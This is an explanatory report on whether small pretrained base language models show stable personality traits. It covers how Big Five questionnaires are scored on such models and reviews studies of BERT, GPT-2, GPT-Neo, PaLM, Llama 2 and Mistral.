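# Personality in Pretrained Base Language Models: Do Small Models Have Stable Dispositions?

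## What a base model is and how its personality is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A base model is a language model trained only on this task. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further to follow instructions or match human preferences. The result is a tuned model, also called an "instruct model" or "chat model". In *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, Ye, Jin and colleagues point out that psychometric research on language models has mostly studied tuned models because most publicly available models are tuned.

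A tendency in a tuned model either existed in the base model or came from later training, and only tests on the base model can show which. This is also true of small models, which here means those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that define the network. Researchers test them for dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way that persist across wordings, occasions and tasks. Having a disposition does not imply having experiences. Ye and colleagues use "personality" to mean systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about a mind behind them.

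### Next-token prediction and the training that follows it

In symbols, a language model is a function f with parameters θ that turns the text so far into a probability for each candidate next token:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

To produce text, software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the output is the same each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a model can give several different answers to one prompt. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are.

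Tuning usually takes several steps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying a model's training texts, describes a common recipe. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. Direct preference optimization uses two responses to the same prompt and trains the model to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces answers and a fixed rule checks them.

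The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training sequence for one family of models, along with the data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material (a stage called midtraining), then 50 billion tokens that included long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning then produced the tuned versions.

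"Base" refers to a stage of training, so a base model may have trained on more than ordinary documents. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. A result from an older base model may not hold for a recent one that has already trained on many examples of an assistant at work.

### Why a base model's answer is a continuation

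A researcher might give a base model the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative", a scale from 1 to 5, and the word "Answer:". The model computes what is likely to come next in a document that begins this way. The document might be a completed survey, a page from a psychology textbook, or a blank web form that continues to the next question. The model's training has not taught it to treat "I" as a reference to itself.

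The text does carry hints about who is writing, and prediction improves when a model uses them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a next-word predictor can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the passage, and that these inferences then shape the continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, while David is secretly after the same job. The base model continued with David writing a lukewarm one. To predict that, a model must represent what David wants. Marks and colleagues use the word persona for a character that a model can simulate in this way, and they stress that the character and the model are different kinds of thing. (Their further claim, that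 post-training selects and refines one such persona, concerns tuned models.)

An answer of 5 to "is talkative" means that "5" was a likely next token in that document. The answer is evidence about the model, rather than the document's implied writer, only if the same tendency appears in different documents.

### The Big Five and its two common tests

Psychologists define personality traits as "relatively enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, and behaviors" (Roberts and colleagues, quoted in *An English list of trait words*). The most used set of traits is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *A methodology for creating and validating psychological stories* briefly describes each, but replaces neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability.

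Two questionnaires appear repeatedly in research on language models. The shorter is the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 items. Each item is a statement that completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent rates agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sixteen of the items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. Before averaging, the scorer replaces an answer x to such an item with 6 − x, so a 5 becomes a 1. The full text of the test is in the PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for personality traits.

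| Trait | High scorers are | BFI items (reverse-keyed) | Ordinary item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic | 8 (3) | Is talkative | Tends to be quiet |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, cooperative, trusting | 9 (4) | Is generally trusting | Starts quarrels with others |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, responsible, dependable | 9 (4) | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
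| Neuroticism | tense, easily upset | 8 (3) | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | intellectual, imaginative | 10 (2) | Has an active imagination | Prefers work that is routine |

The count of nine agreeableness items follows the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page. The PhenX scoring list omits item 42, "Likes to cooperate with others", so anyone who copies that list will score only 43 items.

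The longer questionnaire is the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items that the respondent rates from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Lewis Goldberg built it as a free counterpart to a commercial test, the NEO PI-R. It divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets, with ten items per facet. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, reports that in human samples the IPIP-NEO scales had an average correlation of 0.73 with the corresponding NEO PI-R scales.

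Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. The protection varies between scales. A respondent who answers 5 to all 44 BFI items scores 3.2 on agreeableness, close to the midpoint, but 4.2 on openness, because only two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed. Goldberg aimed for five items in each direction for every IPIP-NEO facet but accepted an imbalance where the statistics favoured one direction. In Johnson's 120-item version of the test, all four anxiety items are keyed in the same direction.

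A second weakness, which affects only language models, is that test items can easily end up in training data. The website of the International Personality Item Pool, the source of the IPIP-NEO, offers over 3,000 items that anyone may copy without permission or fee. Ye and colleagues list such contamination among the main threats to validity, since a model trained on the test items may reproduce memorised patterns.

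### From a prompt to a score

Before scoring, the researcher has to put each item in a prompt template, the fixed text around it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models, some base and some tuned. Its template had an instruction before each item ("Thinking about the statement…") and a description of the answer scale after it. The researchers presented every item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

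Researchers usually test base models with log-probability scoring. They read the probability of each permitted answer as the next token and take the most probable as the model's response, rather than letting the model write freely. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, they can get a similar result with constrained decoding, which uses software to restrict the output to the permitted options. Serapio-García and colleagues read probabilities directly for Google's PaLM models and used constrained decoding for all the others.

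In an invented example, the five answers to the item "Is talkative" have a total probability of 0.40, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens, such as a line break. Dividing each answer's probability by 0.40 gives shares that add up to 1.

| Answer | Raw probability | Share among the five | Answer × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
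| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Total | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The most probable answer is 1, strong disagreement, but the probability-weighted mean is 3.00, exactly neutral. If a slight change of wording moves 0.06 of the probability from answer 1 to answer 5, the most probable answer becomes 5, while the mean rises only to 3.24. A study that reports only the most probable answer would find a complete reversal of personality, while one that reports the mean would find almost no change. The mean also fails to distinguish a model that spreads its probability evenly over the five answers from one that puts it all on 3, since both score 3.00. Published studies use both scoring rules. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared them directly and called the most-likely-option score the cruder one.

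Researchers also have to decide whether to score a label, such as "A" or "5", or the full text of an option, such as "strongly agree". Full texts differ in length and in how common they are, and both affect their probability. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) describes correcting for the first by averaging over the option's length, and for the second by comparing the option's probability with and without the question in front of it. As the title indicates, the choice among these methods changes the results. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) identifies two problems with scoring labels. The most likely first token may not be a label, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may look like a label but be an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

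With free generation, the researcher lets the model write and then extracts an answer from the text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) ran each item 30 times at temperature 1.0 and averaged the results. Its program searched for an answer in a set format. If it found none, it took the last number in the valid range, because models often repeat the scale before answering. This method suits tuned models, but a base model may continue with another question or an essay about questionnaires instead of answering. Free generation and first-token probabilities are also not interchangeable. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models and were more sensitive to prompt format than those answers were.

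Fill-in-the-blank tests measure personality without a rating scale. The researcher leaves a gap in a sentence, such as "I ___ worry about things", and compares the probabilities the model gives to words such as "always" and "never". If the model reads only from left to right, the gap has to come at the end. *MindShift* (2025) rewrote questionnaire statements as texts to complete, so that the same procedure would work for base and tuned models. The main advantage of this format is that continuing an unfinished sentence is an ordinary task for a base model. The drawback is that some words are more common than others, whatever the sentence is about.

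Finally, the researcher can have the model write a story or a social media post and rate the text for signs of each trait. Ye and colleagues describe several ways to rate it: counts of words associated with a trait, classifiers trained on human writing, human judges and other language models. This method is the closest to ordinary use of a model, but the rater's own biases affect the score. Lin had 11 open models rate depression in 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in the scores, and stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for only 10.5%. The figures don't measure how a judge would rate a base model's prose, but they are reason enough not to rely on a single judge.

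### Cronbach's alpha and convergent validity

Reliability is how consistently the items of a test measure one thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₓ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, Σ adds these variances over all the items, and σₓ² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1. Alpha can be negative when items vary in opposite directions, for instance when a respondent agrees with both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". Serapio-García and colleagues required an alpha of at least 0.70.

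Alpha rises with the length of the test. If items have equal variance and correlate with one another at only 0.1, eight of them, the number in the BFI extraversion scale, give an alpha of 0.47, and 60, the number in an IPIP-NEO trait scale, give 0.87. A long test can therefore have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated.

A single model that takes a test once also provides no variance, which in human testing comes from having different respondents. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways researchers handle this. Some treat the model as an individual and check whether its answers stay consistent under small changes. Others treat it as a population and vary the prompts to simulate many respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues took the second approach, combining 50 short biographies with five instructions and five descriptions of the scale to make 1,250 prompts for each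 model.

High alpha does not show that a score means anything. Lin's raters had a median alpha of 0.91, but the correlation between a rater's alpha and its accuracy was only 0.02. Agreement across rewordings correlated with accuracy much more strongly, at 0.71. Lin's explanation is that a model can answer all the items from one overall impression, which makes its answers consistent whether the impression is right or wrong.

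Convergent validity is how strongly two tests of the same trait agree, for example the correlation between extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO and on the BFI.

### Four tests of a stable disposition

The easiest test is repetition, in which the researcher gives the same prompt many times and looks at the spread of the answers. This is informative only when answers are sampled, because log-probability scoring returns practically the same numbers each time. In the example above, the computed score would never change, but about 30% of the valid sampled answers would be 1 and about 25% would be 5. For log-probability scores, it is more useful to measure how concentrated the probability is.

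A harder test of stability is to change the instructions, the order of the options, the labels or the phrasing of the item while keeping the meaning. Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The interviews stayed the same, but the share of people the models flagged as depressed shifted by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85.

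A model's answers to the items for one trait should be consistent with each other, including its answers to reverse-keyed items. A model that leans towards extraversion should assign high probability to agreeing with "is outgoing, sociable" and to disagreeing with "is reserved". Cronbach's alpha summarises this consistency, but comparing ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately is also useful, since a model that favours high numbers will agree with both.

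The last test is whether a model's behaviour matches its questionnaire scores. If a model scores high on agreeableness, its stories, advice and replies should be agreeable too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured behaviour without a rating scale, by presenting a realistic situation and computing how likely the model was to produce each of five prepared responses. It concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent how models behave, and the 2026 study of 25 models also reports a gap between self-report and behaviour. Both studies wrote their questionnaire prompts as instructions with strict rules for the answer, a format made for tuned models, so a base model's behaviour needs its own test.

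It would be unreasonable to require a model to behave identically in every task, since people also vary across situations. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews research in which students rated their own traits in many different situations. Stable differences between persons accounted for about 12% of the variance in one study and about 20% in another. Each person's own pattern of reactions to particular situations accounted for a similar additional share. For example, someone may be agreeable during a game and disagreeable in a quarrel. However, a score that changes with the order in which the answers are printed is a failure of measurement, because that order is not a situation in this sense.

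### Default tendency and the ability to play a character

A personality test measures typical behaviour, whereas an ability test measures how well someone performs. The two are easy to confuse in language models. A model's default tendency is what it produces when the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking. Its ability to portray a character is how well its output fits the one described in the prompt, such as a shy librarian.

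*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains the difference through the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, while a dialogue system never picks one and only makes each answer fit the earlier ones. The set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. On this account, the model also maintains many possible characters at once, and the text so far narrows them down. The invented probabilities for "is talkative" could peak at both 1 and 5 because quiet and talkative writers both remain possible. The mean is then neutral, which doesn't describe either kind of writer.

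A model could therefore portray any character well and have no default personality. The reverse is also possible, and perhaps more likely in a small model. The model could favour one kind of answer and barely change it when the prompt describes a different character. High reliability across prompts with different biographies is good evidence that a model can keep to a description, but much weaker evidence that it has a default, because differences between the biographies caused some of the correlation between test items.

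Researchers measuring a base model's default tendencies have to leave biographies out of the prompt. Even then, no prompt is completely neutral, since a questionnaire suggests the sort of person who fills in questionnaires. The model's default tendencies can therefore only be those that stay the same across many plain prompts of different kinds.

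## Early tests on BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

In 2022, three research groups gave personality questionnaires to language models that had no instruction tuning. Most of the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and each group devised its own way to get answers from them.

BERT, one of the models in the first study, was trained mainly to guess words hidden inside a passage, using the text on both sides, so it isn't a base model in the strict sense. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are ordinary next-token predictors.

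### Filling in the blank

Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, tested BERT-base (110 million parameters) and the smallest GPT-2 (124 million). They used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool, with ten items per trait, and put a blank in each statement, so "I am the life of the party" became "I am {blank} the life of the party". The permitted answers were never, rarely, sometimes, often and always, scored from 1 to 5.

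For BERT, Caron and Srivastava took the most probable adverb for the gap. GPT-2 can't use the words after a gap to fill it, so they computed the probability of the whole sentence with each adverb and kept the most probable version. The extraversion score is 20, plus the answers to the five ordinary items, minus the answers to the five reverse-keyed items. The other traits have different constants, chosen so that every score runs from 0 to 40. The researchers then compared the scores with those of about 1,015,000 people. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows how a respondent who answers "always" to everything would score under their key.

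| Trait | Human median | BERT (percentile) | GPT-2 (percentile) | "Always" to all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 20 | 18 (42) | 21 (54) | 20 |
| Agreeableness | 29 | 27 (39) | 24 (25) | 24 |
| Conscientiousness | 24 | 25 (54) | 29 (73) | 24 |
| Emotional stability | 19 | 22 (60) | 25 (71) | 8 |
| Openness | 29 | 25 (24) | 28 (39) | 28 |

All ten model scores were within 26 percentile points of the human median. Caron and Srivastava took this as a sign that the training text to some extent reflected the distribution of personality in the population. The evidence is weak, because a respondent who answered "always" to every item would also come within 26 points on four of the five traits. GPT-2's answers must have been more varied than that, since answering "always" every time would have given it an emotional stability score of 8. The comparison with people is also loose, because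 the people rated how much they agreed with each item, while the models chose a frequency.

These models may not have been able to use the five adverbs at all. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) had already tested the same adverbs on statements with known answers, such as "rhinoceros [MASK] have fur". BERT-base chose the right one 11% of the time, when random guessing would give 20%. The models tested almost never chose "often" or "rarely". *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) scored GPT-2 on this task by the probability of the whole sentence, as Caron and Srivastava did. The smallest GPT-2 got 9.0%, against 36.1% for always giving the most common answer. If a model can't choose the right adverb for a known fact, its choice of adverb in a personality item may not reflect a trait either. Caron and Srivastava acknowledged that some adverbs are more common in the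 training data, and that this could affect the absolute scores.

The 2022 version of their paper also tests the models with "I" replaced by the 20 most common male and 20 most common female first names in the United States. GPT-2's emotional stability fell from the 71st percentile to the 35th for male names and the 43rd for female names. BERT's conscientiousness was at the 49th percentile for male names and the 68th for female names. These shifts make it hard to treat the scores for "I" as the model's own, though they aren't pure measurement error, because a name changes who the sentence is about.

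### Labelling free text

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, used the same 50 statements, but as prompts for text generation. They collected 30 completions of each statement at temperature 1 and passed every completion to a separate classifier. After "I don't talk a lot", for example, one GPT-2 completion described the writer as "more of an introvert" who was not keen on conversation.

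The classifier was a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each trait, it compared two descriptions of the completion, such as "This response is characterized by extraversion" and the same sentence with "introversion". The researchers converted the resulting probability to a score from 1 to 5 and reported the median. The table shows the results from the paper's 2023 revision, with the spread in brackets.

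| Model | Type | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | base | 3.41 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.39) | 3.07 (0.60) | 3.15 (0.46) | 2.97 (0.47) |
| Transformer-XL | base | 3.86 (0.66) | 3.96 (0.78) | 3.43 (0.69) | 3.36 (0.74) | 4.02 (0.83) |
| XLNet | base | 3.64 (0.87) | 3.73 (0.64) | 3.63 (0.91) | 3.01 (0.70) | 3.55 (0.71) |
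| LLaMA 7B | base | 3.82 (0.85) | 4.01 (0.90) | 3.85 (0.94) | 3.76 (0.82) | 3.62 (1.00) |
| GPT-3 175B | base | 4.19 (1.14) | 3.66 (0.77) | 3.94 (1.10) | 2.79 (1.11) | 3.78 (1.06) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | tuned | 4.41 (0.93) | 3.94 (0.69) | 4.06 (1.24) | 3.79 (0.73) | 3.78 (0.79) |

(XLNet, like BERT, had an unusual training task: it learned to predict words in many different orders.)

Karra and colleagues concluded that each model had its own set of traits. GPT-2's profile is almost flat, though, possibly in part because its answers were long. The researchers had noticed that their classifier scored long passages close to 3, which often contain conflicting traits or none. GPT-2 wrote several sentences per answer, while GPT-3, XLNet and Transformer-XL wrote one. When the researchers scored only the first sentence of each GPT-2 answer, the distributions changed for every trait, most of all for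 openness.

Another problem with the method is that the median depends partly on the mix of statements in the questionnaire. A person can reject the statement "I don't talk a lot", but the model has to continue the text from it. A model that continues sensibly will therefore sound introverted after that item and extraverted after "I am the life of the party".

The most original part of the study is its comparison of models with their training data. Karra and colleagues ran the classifier on samples of four training collections and compared GPT-2 with WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI used to train it. They used the published test portion of WebText because the training portion was never released. To measure the gap, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to shift to match another. The distances were small for text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt,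 from 0.025 for openness to 0.102 for agreeableness, and ranged from 0.139 to 0.630 with the questionnaire statements as prompts.

The researchers inferred that GPT-2 inherits the traits of its training data, but that the questionnaire is needed to bring out the model's own traits. The first claim is nearly true by construction, since a model trained to imitate WebText should produce text that a classifier can't tell from WebText. The second is harder to accept, because a disposition should stay stable across prompts, and the profile changed as soon as the prompts did.

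They also tried to change GPT-2's traits by training it further on people's written answers to workplace scenarios, using only answers from the high end of one trait at a time. Training on high-openness answers raised openness from 2.97 to 3.47, but raised extraversion slightly more, from 3.07 to 3.63. Training on high-agreeableness answers lowered agreeableness from 3.41 to 3.33. All five sets of answers raised openness by at least 0.3, which looks more like an effect of the answers' general style than of any particular trait. In a second method, they trained GPT-2 to classify answers as high or low on a trait, then used the altered model to write. With extraversion as the target, the extraversion score rose at three of the five cut-off points and fell at the other two.

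### The Machine Personality Inventory

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) kept the multiple-choice format. Their Machine Personality Inventory has 120-item and 1,000-item versions, both built largely from International Personality Item Pool statements in the second person, such as "You love to help others". The model chooses one of five options, ranging from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate".

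The researchers argued that an average score alone proves nothing, since random answers also have an average. They measured how much a model's answers varied within one trait, after reversing the reverse-keyed items. They called this internal consistency, but it is a standard deviation (σ), not Cronbach's alpha, so a lower value means more consistent answers. For comparison, they calculated σ for each of 619,150 people and averaged the results. Random choice among five options would give a mean of 3 and a σ of 1.41.

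| Respondent | Type | σ across the five traits, 120 items | σ, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | base | 1.41–1.58 | 1.49–1.61 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | base | 1.14–1.56 | 1.34–1.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | tuned | 0.87–1.08 | 0.96–1.07 |
| T0++ 11B | tuned | 0.47–1.05 | 1.02–1.20 |
| GPT-3.5 175B | tuned | 1.22–1.76 | 1.40–1.73 |
| People | | 0.99–1.06 | |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the untuned models lack stable personalities, and that Alpaca and GPT-3.5 are as consistent as people. Their results support the comparison with people for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, which was less consistent than GPT-Neo on four of the five traits in the short test.

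Judging by their scores, the two base models do seem to lack a personality. On the long test, GPT-NeoX had means between 2.98 and 3.05, about what random answers would produce. GPT-Neo had a distinctive profile on the short test, with 4.04 for openness and 2.33 for agreeableness, but on the long test these scores were 3.19 and 3.05. Since the profile disappeared when the researcher added more items of the same kind, it was probably a product of the particular items on the short test.

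A third model, BART, shows what such a product can look like. Jiang and colleagues grouped it with the untuned models, but their appendix states that they used a version with extra training on judging whether sentences follow from each other. It scored 4.00 on extraversion with a σ of 1.73, and 2.17 on agreeableness with a σ of 1.82. If a respondent gives only 1s and 5s, the mean m fixes the spread:

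σ = √((m − 1)(5 − m))

If every score is 1 or 5, a mean of 4.00 gives a standard deviation of 1.73, and a mean of 2.17 gives 1.82. BART's results fit this pattern on all five traits. So after reversal its scores were all 1s and 5s, as they would be if it had given the same extreme answer to every item. Its apparent extraversion would then come from the number of reverse-keyed items in each scale. GPT-Neo's short-test scores lean the same way on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a milder form of this response bias may explain part of its profile.

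These results don't isolate the effect of tuning. Alpaca is a tuned version of LLaMA 7B, but the researchers did not test LLaMA 7B itself. The models also differed in size and training data, and the researchers wrote a separate prompt template for nearly every model to get the most usable answers from it. GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX may have failed at the lettered multiple-choice format, and we can infer little from that about how they continue ordinary prose.

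### Which tests of stability the studies ran

The three studies covered different parts of what a stable disposition requires, and later work applied much stricter tests of validity.

| Study | Repetition | Changed wording | Consistency between items | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caron and Srivastava | Not informative (computed probabilities) | Partly | No | Only after added text |
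| Karra and colleagues | Yes, 30 completions | No | No | No separate measure |
| Jiang and colleagues | No (temperature 0) | Not for base models | Yes | Tuned model only |

In the version published in 2023, *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava tried a second format, "I {blank} that I am the life of the party", with degrees of agreement as the answers. They used it to check that scores still changed to match added text, but did not report whether the original profiles stayed the same in the new format.

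The behaviour test had GPT-2 write 50 tokens after a personality statement and a neutral opening, such as "I am always interested in people. When I have work to do, I". Only the generated text was then placed before the questionnaire. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those from the original statements, so GPT-2 carried some of the described personality into its writing. But every prompt included a personality statement, so the test can't show whether GPT-2's writing without one matches its default profile.

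Jiang and colleagues had people judge short essays about everyday situations. GPT-3.5 wrote the essays under instructions to show a given trait, so the judgments are evidence of how well a tuned model can portray a character.

The first two studies gave GPT-2 the same 50 statements, so their results can be compared. Conscientiousness ranked highest in Caron and Srivastava's raw scores, followed by openness, emotional stability, agreeableness and extraversion. In Karra and colleagues' medians, agreeableness ranked highest and openness lowest. The rank correlation between the two orders is zero, so the two methods don't confirm each other. However, five traits are too few for a firm conclusion, and Karra and colleagues don't give the size of their GPT-2.

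### How far added text moved the scores

Caron and Srivastava mainly wanted to know whether putting text in front of the items would change a model's scores. They first used the questionnaire's own statements as this text. For each trait, they filled each of the ten items with each of the five adverbs, placed the resulting statement before the test and recomputed the score. They rated the expected effect of each statement from −2 to +2. "I am always the life of the party" should raise extraversion, so it gets +2, while the same statement with "sometimes" gets 0.

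| Expected effect | BERT: mean change in score (standard deviation) | GPT-2: mean change in score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.4 (7.5) | −7.3 (6.4) |
| −1 | −3.2 (4.8) | −4.6 (4.3) |
| 0 | 0.0 (4.5) | −2.1 (4.2) |
| +1 | +2.4 (6.2) | 0.0 (3.1) |
| +2 | +4.0 (8.3) | +1.6 (5.8) |

The scores moved in the expected direction. Within single items, the correlation between expected and actual change had a median of 0.84 for BERT and 0.81 for GPT-2. The means were only 0.40 and 0.54 because the correlation was close to −1 for some items. The researchers suggested that the models had trouble with double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself".

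Copying is another possible explanation. If a model repeated the adverb from the added statement in all ten answers, extraversion would stay at 20 because its items are balanced. On the other four traits, the correlation would be +1 for most items and −1 for the rest, with an average of 0.35, purely because of how the items are keyed. Caron and Srivastava corrected for cases where the added statement and the test item were the same, which reduced the means to 0.25 and 0.40, but this doesn't remove copying from one item to another.

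Their experiment with free text avoids most of this problem. They recruited 404 people online, who took the original questionnaire and wrote a short description of their personality. When the researchers put a description before the questionnaire items, the models' scores correlated with the writer's scores at 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the model and how they filtered the data. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variance. For models of this size, that shows a real ability to pick up a character from a paragraph and answer accordingly.

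The models could still have had a profile of their own, since people also answer differently when asked to play someone else. The result would count against a fixed profile if irrelevant text moved the scores about as much as a personality description, but Caron and Srivastava did not test irrelevant passages. The closest comparison is the row for "sometimes", where the expected effect is zero. BERT's average change there was also zero, but the standard deviation was 4.5 points, more than the average effect of the strongest positive statements.

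They also put self-descriptions from Reddit, 1,119 in all, in front of the items. Adding the average changes to the original scores brings BERT and GPT-2 closer together on all five traits. Their conscientiousness scores started at 25 and 29, and both ended at about 28.7. The text in front of the items seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

Work on other tasks also suggests that small changes to a prompt can affect the predictions of models of this kind. Lialin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy at predicting the last word of a sentence rose from 3% to 52.9% when they added a full stop. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, showed that BERT-large completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", so it may also mishandle negated items such as "I {blank} do not have a good imagination". They also put a single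 misleading word in front of factual sentences, and with "Talk?" in front, BERT-large completed "Birds can" with "talk".

Kassner and Schütze ran the comparison that the personality study lacked, between the effects of relevant and irrelevant text. On one large set of facts that BERT-large had got right, putting a plausible wrong answer before the sentence made the model fail 59.9% of the time, while putting a random word there made it fail 22.1% of the time.

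## Six base models judged by the standards of human personality tests

The 2022 studies did not fully check whether a base model's scores met the standards psychologists set for human tests. In 2023, Serapio-García and colleagues ran those checks on five models from Google's PaLM family, only one of which, PaLM 62B, was a base model. They later added 13 more models, including five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The peer-reviewed article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Its abstract repeats the original conclusion that the evidence for reliable and valid scores is stronger for larger models and for tuned ones. In the results for individual models, however, the evidence gets stronger with size only among tuned models.

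Only two of the six base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are small by this report's definition. Each of the six has a tuned counterpart of the same size, which the earlier studies lacked.

### How one model became 1,250 respondents

The 1,250 prompt combinations served as simulated respondents. Each prompt began "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description", followed by one of the 50 biographies. The prompt then gave one of five introductions to the item (such as "Considering the statement"), the item itself and one of five wordings of the answer scale.

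Each simulated respondent answered 419 items: all 300 from the IPIP-NEO, all 44 from the BFI and 75 from other tests. Each model gave 523,750 answers in total. The researchers used the same combinations for every test, so they could pair a respondent's extraversion scores from different tests.

The biographies came from PersonaChat, a collection of dialogues. One begins "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." A few mention something close to a trait ("I'm usually very shy"), but most list jobs, pets, relatives and favourite foods. Two are near copies of others. A man called Tom who likes pizza appears twice with his sentences reordered, and a widowed photographer appears twice with small changes. The sample is therefore closer to 48 people questioned in 25 wordings each than to 1,250 separate people. The researchers judged the variation not random enough for conventional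 factor analysis, the usual way to check which items belong together.

The researchers took the most probable point on the scale as the model's answer, and then applied four checks:

- **Reliability.** Three statistics had to reach 0.70 for every trait. Besides Cronbach's alpha, these were Guttman's λ₆, which reflects how well each item can be predicted from all the others, and McDonald's ω, which reflects how far the items share one underlying factor.
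- **Convergent validity.** Scores for the same trait on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI had to correlate at 0.60 or more.
- **Discriminant validity.** Those same-trait correlations had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Extraversion on one test should go with extraversion on the other, and much less with agreeableness.
- **Criterion validity.** Scores had to relate to 11 other scales, on subjects such as mood, aggression and creativity, as they do in people.

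### What the base models scored

The table gives the range of alpha over the five IPIP-NEO traits, then the average correlations between the two tests. The last column ignores the sign of each correlation.

| Model | Type | Alpha | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | base | 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
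| Llama 2-Chat 7B | tuned | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | base | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | tuned | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | base | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
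| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | tuned | 0.82 or more | 0.80 | 0.40 |

No base model reached an alpha of 0.70 on any trait. In each of the six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model had better convergent validity on all five traits.

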